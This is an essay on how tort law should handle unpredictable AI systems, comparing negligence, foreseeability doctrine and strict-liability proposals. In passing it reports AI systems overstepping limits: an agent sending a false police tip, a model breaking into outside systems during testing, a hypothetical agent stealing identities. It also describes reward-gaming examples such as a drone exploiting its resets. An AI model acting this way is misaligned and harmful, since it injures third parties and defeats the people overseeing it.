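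Economists disagree about whether uncertainty leads firms to invest more or less in precaution. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo (2017), in *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, conclude that managers who dislike uncertainty invest too much in precaution, and contrast this with earlier findings that uncertainty makes firms invest less. All these results come from mathematical models. They support a definite standard that an optimistic firm cannot argue its way around more clearly than they support a standard that rises with ambiguity. Teitelbaum, and Chakravarty and Kelsey, also assume that the ambiguity does not confuse the court, but with a new AI system, the judge may know less about the risk than the developer does.

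### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Franzoni follows Ellsberg in denying that ambiguity aversion is just an error, like the belief that a coin is due to come up heads. If it were, there would be little reason to build it into the law. But people who prefer the black ball do not usually want to change their minds after someone explains the pattern to them, and it seems reasonable to doubt a probability that rests on very little evidence.

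Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept a similar test, that a choice is rational if people do not regret it once they have seen it analysed. But they think ambiguity aversion fails this test when people make several decisions in a row, because it can lead them to let money they have already spent affect their choices, or to avoid useful information.

In the urn example, suppose you have bet on red or yellow after turning down a bet on black or yellow. A friend offers to look at the ball and tell you whether it is yellow. If it is, you would have won with either bet. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red, and you would probably prefer black, as you did before. You would then want to switch to the bet you turned down. If you foresee this, you might pay your friend not to tell you. This is awkward for anyone who wants more testing out of respect for ambiguity aversion, because the same preference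 can lead people to refuse the results.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that specialists regard such cases as minor inconveniences. Someone could also be ambiguity averse about a single bet but make an exception for useful information, although that would be hard to turn into a consistent theory.

They also offer an explanation of the urn choices that matters more for AI. In everyday life, a person who offers you a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it is sensible to be wary. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can rig anything. But AI developers choose what to test and what to publish, and they often know more than the public. If a company can test a system and reports nothing, people have some reason to suspect that the results were bad, or that the company preferred not to look. On this account, it can be rational to be wary of an untested AI system.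 But wary people should then raise their estimate of the risk itself, which the Hand formula already includes as a higher P.

### Should courts honour it?

Chakravarty and Kelsey distinguish the physical harm an injurer can cause a victim from the loss an ambiguity-averse victim suffers beforehand by facing unknown odds. They think the law should clearly try to control the first, but expect controlling the second to be more controversial. They also suggest that a court could reasonably hold itself to a higher standard of rationality than the people before it.

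One objection is that money spent on testing less predictable systems can't be spent elsewhere. Viscusi, in *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks*, warns that policies driven by people's reactions to ambiguous risks may misallocate regulatory resources. People who are injured because the testing money went to a less predictable system have a stronger complaint than people who merely dislike the uncertainty. Anxiety can still count as part of the loss, but only with evidence that people are worried, and their choices about coloured balls in experiments aren't enough.

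The victim's point of view can also affect the standard when nobody is ambiguity averse, because reasonable people can disagree about the probability of harm when evidence is scarce. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, argues that under negligence the standard should follow the victim's beliefs, as long as they are compatible with the evidence, because the victim bears the loss. Suppose a delivery robot could cause a $100,000 accident, and a $1,500 precaution would prevent it. The company puts the chance of an accident at 1%, which makes the expected harm $1,000, while the residents put it at 2%, which makes it $2,000. On Franzoni's approach, the company must take the precaution because it costs less than the harm the residents expect.

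The approach can also lower the standard. If the residents trusted the robot and put the chance at 0.5%, the company would not have to take the precaution even if its own engineers put the chance at 2%. That seems wrong if the engineers know something the residents don't, although Franzoni has in mind people who interpret the same evidence differently. The approach does give a company that thinks the residents are exaggerating the risk a useful incentive to run more tests and show them the results, because fewer beliefs are compatible with a larger body of evidence.

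## The view that developers answer for unpredictability they chose

The reason a system is unpredictable starts to matter when someone sues over an accident that nobody foresaw. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, so the developer can argue that a reasonable person could not have foreseen a failure that surprised even the engineers who built the system. If courts accept this defence, developers of unpredictable systems will escape liability more often than developers of predictable ones. That seems unfair if they chose to make their systems unpredictable.

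Whether the defence works depends largely on how broadly one describes the accident. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer would say, narrowly, that the agent's planning methods interacted with this hospital's data in a way no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The family would say, more broadly, that a scheduling system made a scheduling mistake and a patient who urgently needed surgery did not get it. Both descriptions are true, but only the family's describes a foreseeable accident.

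Neither side can win by describing the accident as narrowly or as broadly as possible, because any accident is unforeseeable when described in enough detail and foreseeable when "software fails and someone gets hurt" is enough. Courts have to choose a level of detail between these extremes, and they do so at up to three stages of a case.

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach was the proximate cause of the injury, meaning that they were connected closely enough for liability to be fair. For breach, most American courts describe the risk fairly broadly. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same risks.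 For proximate cause, the injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, and a claim may fail if the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events.

Courts differ most on duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Most states still do, and most of their courts consider whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable. In New York, the hospital agent's developer might therefore win before a jury heard anything about its testing. In Oregon, where courts in effect presume a duty, the family would get past this stage.

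### Are AI errors foreseeable?

Selbst discusses a hypothetical by another law professor, Ryan Calo, about a hybrid car that is free to experiment with ways of saving fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Its designers had foreseen crashes and breakdowns, but not poisoning.

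In 2020, Selbst thought this unrealistic because AI systems were single-purpose tools that failed within their purpose. A diagnostic tool might misdiagnose someone, but that is the harm one would expect from it. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. An action outside the game, such as phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing, would have been unpredictable in a different sense.

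This is less reassuring now that companies sell agents for almost any task on a computer. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was closer to the bomb threat than to the strange move. Selbst expected that the category of harm might become harder to foresee as systems became more general. Paradoxically, he added, more of what a system does may count as foreseeable if everyone knows that it could do anything. A company that sells an agent as able to do nearly anything can hardly claim that it expected only one kind of accident.

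Herbosch, who also thinks the type of error is generally foreseeable, compares relying on AI to taking any other risk. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool knows it is sometimes wrong, so a court can ask whether taking that risk was reasonable.

Selbst accepts most of this but thinks it leaves a practical problem. Suppose the tool is wrong for 2% of patients and the doctor cannot tell which. If it is reasonable to use the tool at all, the doctor could have done nothing more for those patients. A court must either excuse all these errors or hold the doctor liable for every one, which would be strict liability. Selbst therefore calls such errors "functionally" unforeseeable, even though they would probably count as foreseeable under current doctrine.

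That is a stronger argument for doctors than for developers. If more testing and repair would cut the tool's error rate from 2% to 1%, the developer can prevent half the errors without knowing which patients they would affect.

Developers also seem reluctant to use the defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT, the complaint alleges that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. These cases are few and recent, but so far the parties dispute how good the testing was.

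### Unpredictability as a design choice

Other scholars had already argued that courts should describe AI accidents broadly. Abungu adds a reason why developers, rather than the people they injure, should bear the cost of unexpected accidents. The argument starts from the way engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but doesn't consider where the water comes from.

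Abungu argues that when developers train a large neural network, they specify the result they want and leave the training process to find a way to produce it. In reinforcement learning, for example, they define a reward and the system finds its own strategies for earning it. Developers could often use written rules or a simple decision tree, which people can follow step by step, but they usually prefer the accuracy and scale of a neural network. Since the system's opacity and unpredictability result from that preference, Abungu thinks developers should not be able to use them as an excuse.

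One objection is that very complex systems are inherently unpredictable, and nobody chooses this. Abungu replies that developers still choose to build such systems, and that more reflective design could make them less opaque. Another objection is that AI companies spend a lot on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Abungu regards this research as mostly a reaction to problems the companies created by putting performance first.

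Developers might also point out that the whole industry builds systems this way. Abungu answers that American courts have often found that an industry's customs fell short of reasonable care. That is correct, but it shows only that a common design choice can be negligent, not that this one is.

### Abungu's reform

Abungu's proposal covers personal injuries caused by agents that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. It would keep the existing law where it already favours injured people, replace detailed inquiries into duty with a broad category, and leave those inquiries to the jury.

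| Stage | Who usually decides | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Count any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |
| Breach | Jury | None |
| Proximate cause | Jury | None |

Oregon would need no change. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons override it, and Abungu would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones, such as national security. The law would change most in states like New York, where the broad category in the table would replace the inquiry into the particular injury.

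The heart patient's family would then reach a jury without showing that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The developer could still tell the jury that it had tested the agent with reasonable care, or that the death came about through an unexpected chain of events. This change would help many injured people, who would at least have their evidence heard. But it would not require the developer of a less predictable agent to do more testing, because the standard of care would stay the same.

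The reform also doesn't closely match its justification. Abungu would not require injured people to trace their injury to a particular design choice, so the broad duty would cover a developer that did everything possible to make its agent predictable as well as one that made no effort. If the wrong is choosing unpredictability, one would expect the law to treat those two developers differently. The natural place to do so is in the test for breach, but Abungu proposes no change there.

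Another worry, raised by the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee, so negligence liability for such harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to the jury, that compensation is worthwhile in itself, and that liability might push developers towards more transparent designs.

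### When ignorance is an excuse

A moral argument underlies the legal one. Suppose a driver deliberately leaves their glasses at home and hits a cyclist they could not see. Not seeing the cyclist doesn't excuse the driver, because it resulted from their leaving the glasses behind. This is culpable ignorance, or ignorance that results from one's own earlier wrongdoing.

However, a developer who chose an unpredictable design is to blame for what it unexpectedly does only if the choice was unreasonable, or if they neglected to find out what the system would do or to warn people about it. Similarly, a surgeon may choose a new operation with poorly understood side effects because the old one kills more patients. If a side effect then surprises everyone, the surgeon is not to blame for failing to foresee it, provided they had found out what they reasonably could and told the patient about the uncertainty.

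Smart and colleagues develop an account of that neglect. They treat fault as a failure to educate, and divide it into four kinds, which are easy to apply to the hospital:

- A syntactic failure occurs when developers do not explain how the system might misidentify things in the world. The agent might read a handwritten "urgent" as "urology".
- A semantic failure occurs when software does not capture what people meant. The hospital asks for efficient use of its operating rooms, and the developer programs the agent to maximise the number of operations per day, which favours short, routine ones.
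- A testing failure occurs when a necessary test is missing or badly done. Perhaps nobody tried the agent on a day with more urgent patients than operating rooms.
- A warning failure occurs when users do not learn about a problem they could have avoided. The developer might not tell the hospital that it has never tried the agent on emergencies.

A developer can avoid all of these without predicting the particular error that kills someone. If nobody tested the agent on a busy day, the developer can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have guessed which patient the agent would push down the list. On this account, the hospital is also partly at fault for the missing test if it never mentioned that it would use the agent for emergencies.

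This view is less helpful on when a developer can stop improving a system. Discussing the fatal Tesla crash in which the car mistook a truck for a cloud, Smart and colleagues ask how many more such cases there are and how anyone would list them. Herbosch argues that at some point, further improvement costs more than it is worth. That leads back to the Hand formula, which a developer can apply only to the kinds of failure it has thought of.

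### What predictability would cost

Abungu's argument assumes that developers could have made their systems more predictable. How much more predictable, and what they would have had to give up, depends on the task. Written rules might schedule operations quite well, because the right schedule depends mostly on a few facts about each patient. But no set of written rules can navigate unfamiliar websites as a general-purpose agent does. Abungu accepts that simpler designs are usually less accurate or harder to scale. For the most capable agents, choosing a simple design would mostly mean not building the agent.

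Even a simple design may be unpredictable. The robot vacuum cleaner that sucked in a sleeping woman's hair was simple by the standards of autonomous systems.

Developers can also make a system more predictable by limiting what it may do. Selbst retells the story of a drone that was learning to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, its trainers switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned that the fastest way to the centre was to leave the circle. If the drone had only advised a human pilot, the pilot would have ignored that advice. For many agents, requiring human approval of risky actions would be far cheaper than a new design. But people are bad at supervising machines that rarely need intervention. Selbst describes drivers who cannot take over quickly enough from a partly automated car, and doctors who learn to ignore a system that gives too many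 warnings.

Even when a predictable system is available, it may do more harm than an unpredictable one. Suppose a rule-based scheduler leads to six avoidable deaths per 100,000 patients, all of familiar kinds. A learned scheduler leads to four, including one of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. It would be odd to blame the hospital or the developer for choosing the learned scheduler, since the rule-based one would lead to two more deaths per 100,000 patients.

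Now suppose each scheduler would lead to four deaths if nobody checked its work. Staff know where the rule-based scheduler goes wrong, so they can prevent two deaths by checking those cases. They do not know where to look for the learned scheduler's mistakes, so they prevent none. If the two cost about the same and are otherwise equally useful, the hospital should use the rule-based one. Herbosch similarly argues that explainable systems let a supervisor prevent more harm with the same effort. Herbosch adds that where people used to do the job, the comparison should include not using AI at all.

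This is the most convincing form of the view, but it mostly agrees with the expected-harm view. As with the two delivery robots, the Hand formula already requires the safer choice if courts treat the choice of system as a precaution. A court that took the learned scheduler as given, and asked only whether the hospital could have prevented a death while using it, would overlook the hospital's choice of scheduler.

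### The malfunction rule

The injured person still has to prove that the developer was careless, and usually knows far less about the system than the developer. Finding an expert witness may also be hard. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent safety testers used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the companies' models.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, under which some failures are enough by themselves to get a case to a jury, is partly a response to this problem. It resembles the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the developer probably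 either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about it and released the model anyway.

The strength of that inference depends on how much care reduces failures. Suppose half of all developers are careless and their chatbots endorse a user's violent delusions once in a million conversations, while careful developers' chatbots do so once in ten million. If all the chatbots get equal use, careless developers account for 91% of these failures. But if the behaviour is so hard to find that careful testing cuts the rate by only a fifth, careless developers account for 56%. If no test could find it, a failure would not be evidence of carelessness.

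The rule therefore works best for failures that a good test would have caught, and worst for truly unpredictable ones. Ramakrishnan mainly proposes a mild version, in which the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to, and the developer can respond with evidence of its testing. The jury can then consider how hard the failure was to find. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer loses unless it proves that it took care. Under that version, a careful developer with poor records might lose over a failure that no testing would have revealed.

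### Proving that a test would have helped

An injured person who proves that the developer tested too little must also show that the lack of testing caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that this will often be very difficult. As Ramakrishnan summarises the objection, the injured person has to show that with more testing, the developer would have withheld the model or added a safeguard that prevented the harm. This may be hard to establish because AI models are so opaque.

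The ordinary standard of proof is "more likely than not". Suppose a test the developer didn't run had a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and the developer had an 80% chance of acting on the result. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is then 48% (0.6 × 0.8), so the injured person loses because that is not more than 50%.

If courts applied this standard strictly, developers could skip many worthwhile tests without being held liable. Suppose a fault has an expected harm of $2,000, and a $300 test has a 40% chance of leading the developer to fix it. The test would prevent $800 of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But a developer that skipped it could argue after every accident that the test would probably not have helped, and would never have to pay damages. This argument gets stronger as faults get harder to find, so unpredictability again helps the developer.

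Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a seller fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the buyer would have heeded a warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed that he was missing. The captain did not try to rescue him. The court ordered the defendant to pay full damages, even though a search might well have failed. A skipped safety test is rather like the skipped search, because either would have helped only if it had found something.

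In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi stated a more general rule. If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident "of that very sort" then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The rule suits cases of skipped testing, which is careless because it lets faults reach users. But it again raises the problem of how to describe the accident. If the developer failed to test how the hospital agent handles busy days, and the agent then misranked a patient on a quiet day, the lawyers will argue about whether that was the same sort of accident.

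Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. The developer that skipped the $300 test would then pay 40% of the damages, or $800 on average, so it would do better to run the test. Another option is to make the developer prove that the test would not have helped. The European Commission proposed a similar shift in the burden of proof in 2022. Herbosch expects that shifting the burden would at least encourage companies to keep careful records.

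Records matter because they give AI cases an advantage over cases about lost sailors. If the developer has kept the version of the model that caused the harm, experts can run the test the developer omitted and count how often it reveals the fault. They do not need to trace what happened inside the model, which answers part of Weil's objection. But because they know what to look for, they may design a better test than a reasonable developer would have run before the accident. They cannot show directly that the developer would have acted on the result, although the developer's response to earlier bad results would be good evidence.

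The case for shifting the burden of proof is stronger if the developer has deleted the model or its logs. Abungu points out that American courts have sometimes done this when the defendant's conduct made the evidence hard to get, as in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). But relaxed rules about causation help only people who have first shown that the developer was careless. When a system does something nobody had thought of, there may be no particular test the developer should have run.

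## The view that unpredictable systems call for strict liability

Under strict liability, nobody has to identify the test that the developer should have run, because the developer pays for the harm however long it tested. Supporters think this suits systems that fail in ways no known precaution would prevent, because whether the developer took enough care is the wrong question when no amount of care would have been enough.

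Suppose a developer has run every worthwhile test on a new model, and the remaining expected harm is $3 million. Releasing the model would earn $2 million. If courts consider only the tests, the developer is not negligent, so it releases the model and other people bear the $3 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $3 million itself, so it doesn't release the model. It also has a reason to run any further test that would save more in damages than it costs, without a court having to identify those tests.

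Strict liability also removes an odd result of negligence in the example of the two delivery robots, where the robot that might fail anywhere was cheaper to run. That robot would now cost its developer 50 cents a trip in damages, while keeping the other one off wet ramps would cost five cents, so a developer with a choice would use the more predictable robot. If only the unpredictable robot can do the job, strict liability will compensate the people it injures but, like a higher standard of care, will not make the developer slow it down.

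### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that are dangerous however carefully people do them. In the 2024 article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developing frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) belongs in this category, along with blasting and keeping a pet tiger.

Courts usually take their test from the Restatements, influential summaries of American law by the American Law Institute. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI would pass this test. For the release of a frontier model, the factors point in different directions:

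| Factor | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Disputed, and different for each model |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Plausible if the model could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid |
| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Probably met, since no test can rule out every failure |
| Extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Few companies train such models, but a great many people use them |
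| Inappropriateness to the place | Hard to apply to something people use over the internet |
| Extent to which danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to show for a model with many ordinary uses |

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

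Section 20 of the Third Restatement has a shorter test with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Unpredictability may explain why care does not remove the risk, but it does not by itself make the risk highly significant or the activity uncommon. For example, nobody can guarantee that a recipe app will never suggest something disgusting, but a disgusting recipe poses little risk of physical harm.

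The word "foreseeable" also makes it hard for strict liability to avoid arguments about foreseeability. People who blast rock know that stones will fly, even though they cannot predict where each one will land. The Second Restatement also limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and Weil accepts a similar limit. If a court classified frontier models as abnormally dangerous because they might help someone make a pathogen, someone the police arrested after a false tip would probably still have to prove negligence.

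### Tigers and dogs

Someone whose tiger bites a visitor is strictly liable, even if they caged it carefully. Under the traditional rule, a dog owner is liable for a bite only if they were negligent or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. Many American states have since passed stricter laws on dog bites.

The traditional rule for dogs conflicts with the idea that unpredictability explains why the law treats tigers and dogs differently. The idea seems plausible because even a tame tiger may attack without warning. But a dog's owner becomes strictly liable after learning that it bites, and that knowledge makes the dog more predictable. Strict liability for tigers also covers only dangers that are characteristic of tigers. A guest who tripped over a sleeping one would have to prove negligence, although that accident is much more surprising than a bite.

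Courts also look at the species more than the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), an English court held a circus strictly liable after a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth with people inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. Bulls are dangerous and often bad-tempered, but their keepers have usually been liable only for negligence, because farms need bulls.

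The law imposes strict liability on people who keep tigers mainly because tigers can kill people and hardly anyone needs to keep one. Their unpredictability matters because it makes training an inadequate precaution. By analogy, the case for strict liability for a frontier model depends first on how much harm the model could do.

### The European Parliament's proposal

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, which it defined partly by their unpredictability. A system would have been high-risk if it operated autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm in a way that was random and went beyond what people could reasonably expect. Legislators would also have considered how severe and likely the harm was. Operators would have had to carry insurance, and could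 not have defended themselves by showing that they were careful or that the system had acted on its own. Their liability for deaths and injuries would have been capped at €2 million.

An annex was supposed to list the high-risk systems, so legislators would have had to identify in advance which systems would cause unexpected harm. The definition, read literally, might also exclude a system that injured people often but always in the same way.

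The Commission did not take up strict liability. Its 2022 proposal on the burden of proof kept liability for fault, and it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As in American law, injured people must prove a defect but not carelessness. In most cases, the maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Unpredictability may therefore help the maker of a learned system avoid paying.

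Even with a better definition, applying strict liability only to unpredictable systems could lead to more deaths. Of the two hospital schedulers, the rule-based one led to six deaths per 100,000 patients and the learned one to four. If only the learned scheduler carried strict liability, its developer would pay for those four deaths, while a careful developer of the rule-based one would pay for none. Some developers would then sell the rule-based scheduler instead. Legislators could avoid this by making both developers strictly liable, but then unpredictability would no longer be the reason for strict liability.

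### American proposals

Henson would drop negligence because it is unclear which dangers a developer should foresee, so a court would struggle to define the developer's duty, and AI's unpredictability makes this harder. Henson would therefore remove common usage and location from the six factors and give weight to the inability to foresee harm. Henson's model is the law on nuclear power, whose dangers were also poorly understood at first. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must buy insurance, and all of them contribute if one accident costs more than that insurance covers. After an especially serious accident, victims have to prove only that it caused their losses. In return, the Act caps the operators' liability.

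Henson's main example is a tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which favoured White patients over Black ones. The harm was serious, but the case is a weak example of unpredictability. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced a bias of this kind to a tool's use of the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, although less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A developer could have found the problem by comparing the tool's scores with patients' health, so negligence would suit the case quite well.

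Weil rejects the nuclear model because it caps a company's liability. The company pays nothing for harm beyond the cap, so it has less incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Weil also thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not how to make a frontier model safe. To deter disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

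In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI with blasting and nuclear waste. Porcaro's main example is a 2026 incident in which an AI model broke into outside computer systems while OpenAI was testing it. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes so fast. Porcaro would make the user of a model and the company hosting it jointly liable. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities only to physical harm, which data theft usually doesn't cause.

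Porcaro's argument relies on a risk that nobody can fully remove. Driving and email also carry such risks, so the important question is how large the remaining risk is. A break-in that stops a hospital's ventilators would fit the doctrine much better than one that exposes test answers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers could not avoid liability by showing that a model had acted unexpectedly. The bill covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. If a model killed 99 people and did no other damage on that scale, their families would have to rely on other law. One more death would make the developer strictly liable for all 100. The bill applies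 to highly capable models from developers that have used very large amounts of computing power, regardless of how predictable the models are.

Legislators need not adopt strict liability to reject the excuse that an AI acted on its own. Ramakrishnan notes that a California law now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. An injured person there may still have to prove negligence.

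*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) describes a narrower Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. The developer of an AI agent would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended or could have foreseen it. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals strangers' identities. If the user could not have foreseen the theft, that would help the victims recover from the developer. The rule is appealing because, without it, victims of theft could have nobody to sue. It also avoids having to decide whether AI in general resembles dynamite.

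### Fairness to the people at risk

Another argument for strict liability does not depend on its effect on developers. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people should pay for harm from risks they impose on others who do not impose similar risks on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so negligence rules should apply if they collide. People on the ground pose no similar risk to pilots, so a pilot whose plane falls on a house should pay even if they flew carefully. The same reasoning accounts for much of the law on animals, since dog owners expose each other to similar risks, while a tiger's owner exposes the neighbors to a much greater one.

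A frontier developer looks more like the pilot above the house. If its AI agent shut down a town's water supply, the residents would not have put the developer at any comparable risk. But the argument depends on the risk being one-sided, and a predictable system can impose a one-sided risk too. Fletcher also thought unavoidable ignorance could excuse someone, which would help a developer whose system did something nobody could have foreseen. The excuse is less convincing if the developer knew that its systems regularly do surprising things.

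Cristina Tilley, another legal scholar, starts from the premise that members of a community owe one another attention. Taking care involves noticing other people, understanding the situation and acting accordingly. In Tilley's view, someone who hands this work to a machine that cannot do it as a human would has not given real care, even if using the machine was reasonable. Tilley therefore favours strict liability for the harm the machine causes.

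Tilley's argument explains why the victim of a careful company might still feel wronged. But it has an odd result when a robotaxi crashes less often than a careful human driver. Using the robotaxi protects pedestrians, yet its operator would owe compensation in cases where the human would not. Some pedestrians might prefer the safer car to a driver's personal attention. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to compensate the people the car hits than as a reason to think the company should have used a human driver.

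Compensation through the courts also costs money. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect if they value the extra safety less than the increase in their insurance costs. Suppose a $10 policy would cover a chatbot user's injuries, but the developer has to charge $18 for the same cover because of legal fees. If strict liability prevents only $3 of harm per user, the user pays $8 more for $3 of benefit. This argument is weaker for the residents whose water supply failed, because they may never have bought anything from the developer.

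### Can the release itself be negligent?

Weil's legal argument for strict liability depends on which questions courts ask in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but usually not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the system at all.

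*Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil's unpublished manuscript from July 2026, applies this to behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. According to Ramakrishnan, who disputes the argument, Weil concludes that a court could not name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have withheld the system. Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do, but a risky release can count as either too little care or too much releasing. Juries rarely hear about this distinction. Under California's standard instructions, they are asked what a reasonably careful person would have done. In the example of the $3 million expected harm, withholding the model would cost the developer $2 million, so releasing it is negligent under the Hand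 formula if nobody else benefits from the release.

Ramakrishnan cites two cases. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a woman died of a lung disease after taking a weight-loss drug. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside her house in England. Lord Reid said that a club should not play on a ground if it could not play there without creating a substantial risk, and that the difficulty of preventing the accident should not count in its favour.

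These cases show that Weil's claim about what negligence law can do is too strong, but they help less with a system whose dangers nobody knows. *Lance* requires that the company knew or should have known how harmful the drug was. In *Bolton*, players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the injured woman lost because the judges thought the risk was too small. A developer with little evidence about its model might make the same argument, although Ramakrishnan would expect a jury to be unimpressed.

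Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was itself too dangerous, either because social norms permit the activity or because judges feel unqualified to decide. For example, most people accept that others may drive for pleasure. Ramakrishnan doubts that they accept the release of an AI system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour, and thinks few courts would stop a jury from hearing such a claim. That seems right for a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, but it is less clear for a popular model that has helped millions of people and injured one in a new way.

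Weil also points out a practical advantage of strict liability. To find a release negligent, a jury has to estimate its expected harm, but the developer usually knows more about the system. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the developer, and it works even if experts disagree about the risk. The advantage is smaller if the developer is too optimistic, because it will then release too many systems under strict liability as well.

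Suppose the release would earn $4 million, with the same $3 million of expected harm. Withholding the model would cost more than it saves, so releasing it is not negligent. The developer would also release it under strict liability, because it would still make $1 million after paying the victims. The rules differ only in who bears the $3 million. Fairness arguments matter more to that question than the dispute about what negligence can cover. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence deliberately concentrates on preventing harm and benefiting society.

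### Sellers, users and common usage

Courts have generally imposed strict liability on people who use dangerous things and refused to impose it on those who sell them. The Third Restatement's commentary gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use rather than the sale. Ramakrishnan thinks the same reasoning would protect AI developers whose customers misuse a model.

This is a good objection if a company sells a copy of a model to a bank and the bank uses it carelessly. It is much weaker if the developer runs the model itself, as Anthropic did when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip. Agents that a customer directs but that run on the developer's computers fall between these cases. The developer sells a service, but it can also watch the agent and switch it off, which a gun maker cannot do after a sale.

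The common-usage condition may become harder to meet. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies, including some outside the United States, become able to build such models. The condition might also fail while there are only a few developers, because frontier models could soon reach most people. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as common even if one company runs them all, because they reach most buildings.

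Limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is hard to defend on grounds of safety. A dangerous activity does not become safer when more people take it up, and the total harm usually rises. The economist Steven Shavell has called this restriction a mistake, and Henson would drop it for AI. Fletcher's argument partly supports it, because people who all drive put each other at similar risk. That is a reason to treat drivers alike, but it doesn't show that a company and the strangers its model injures are in the same position.

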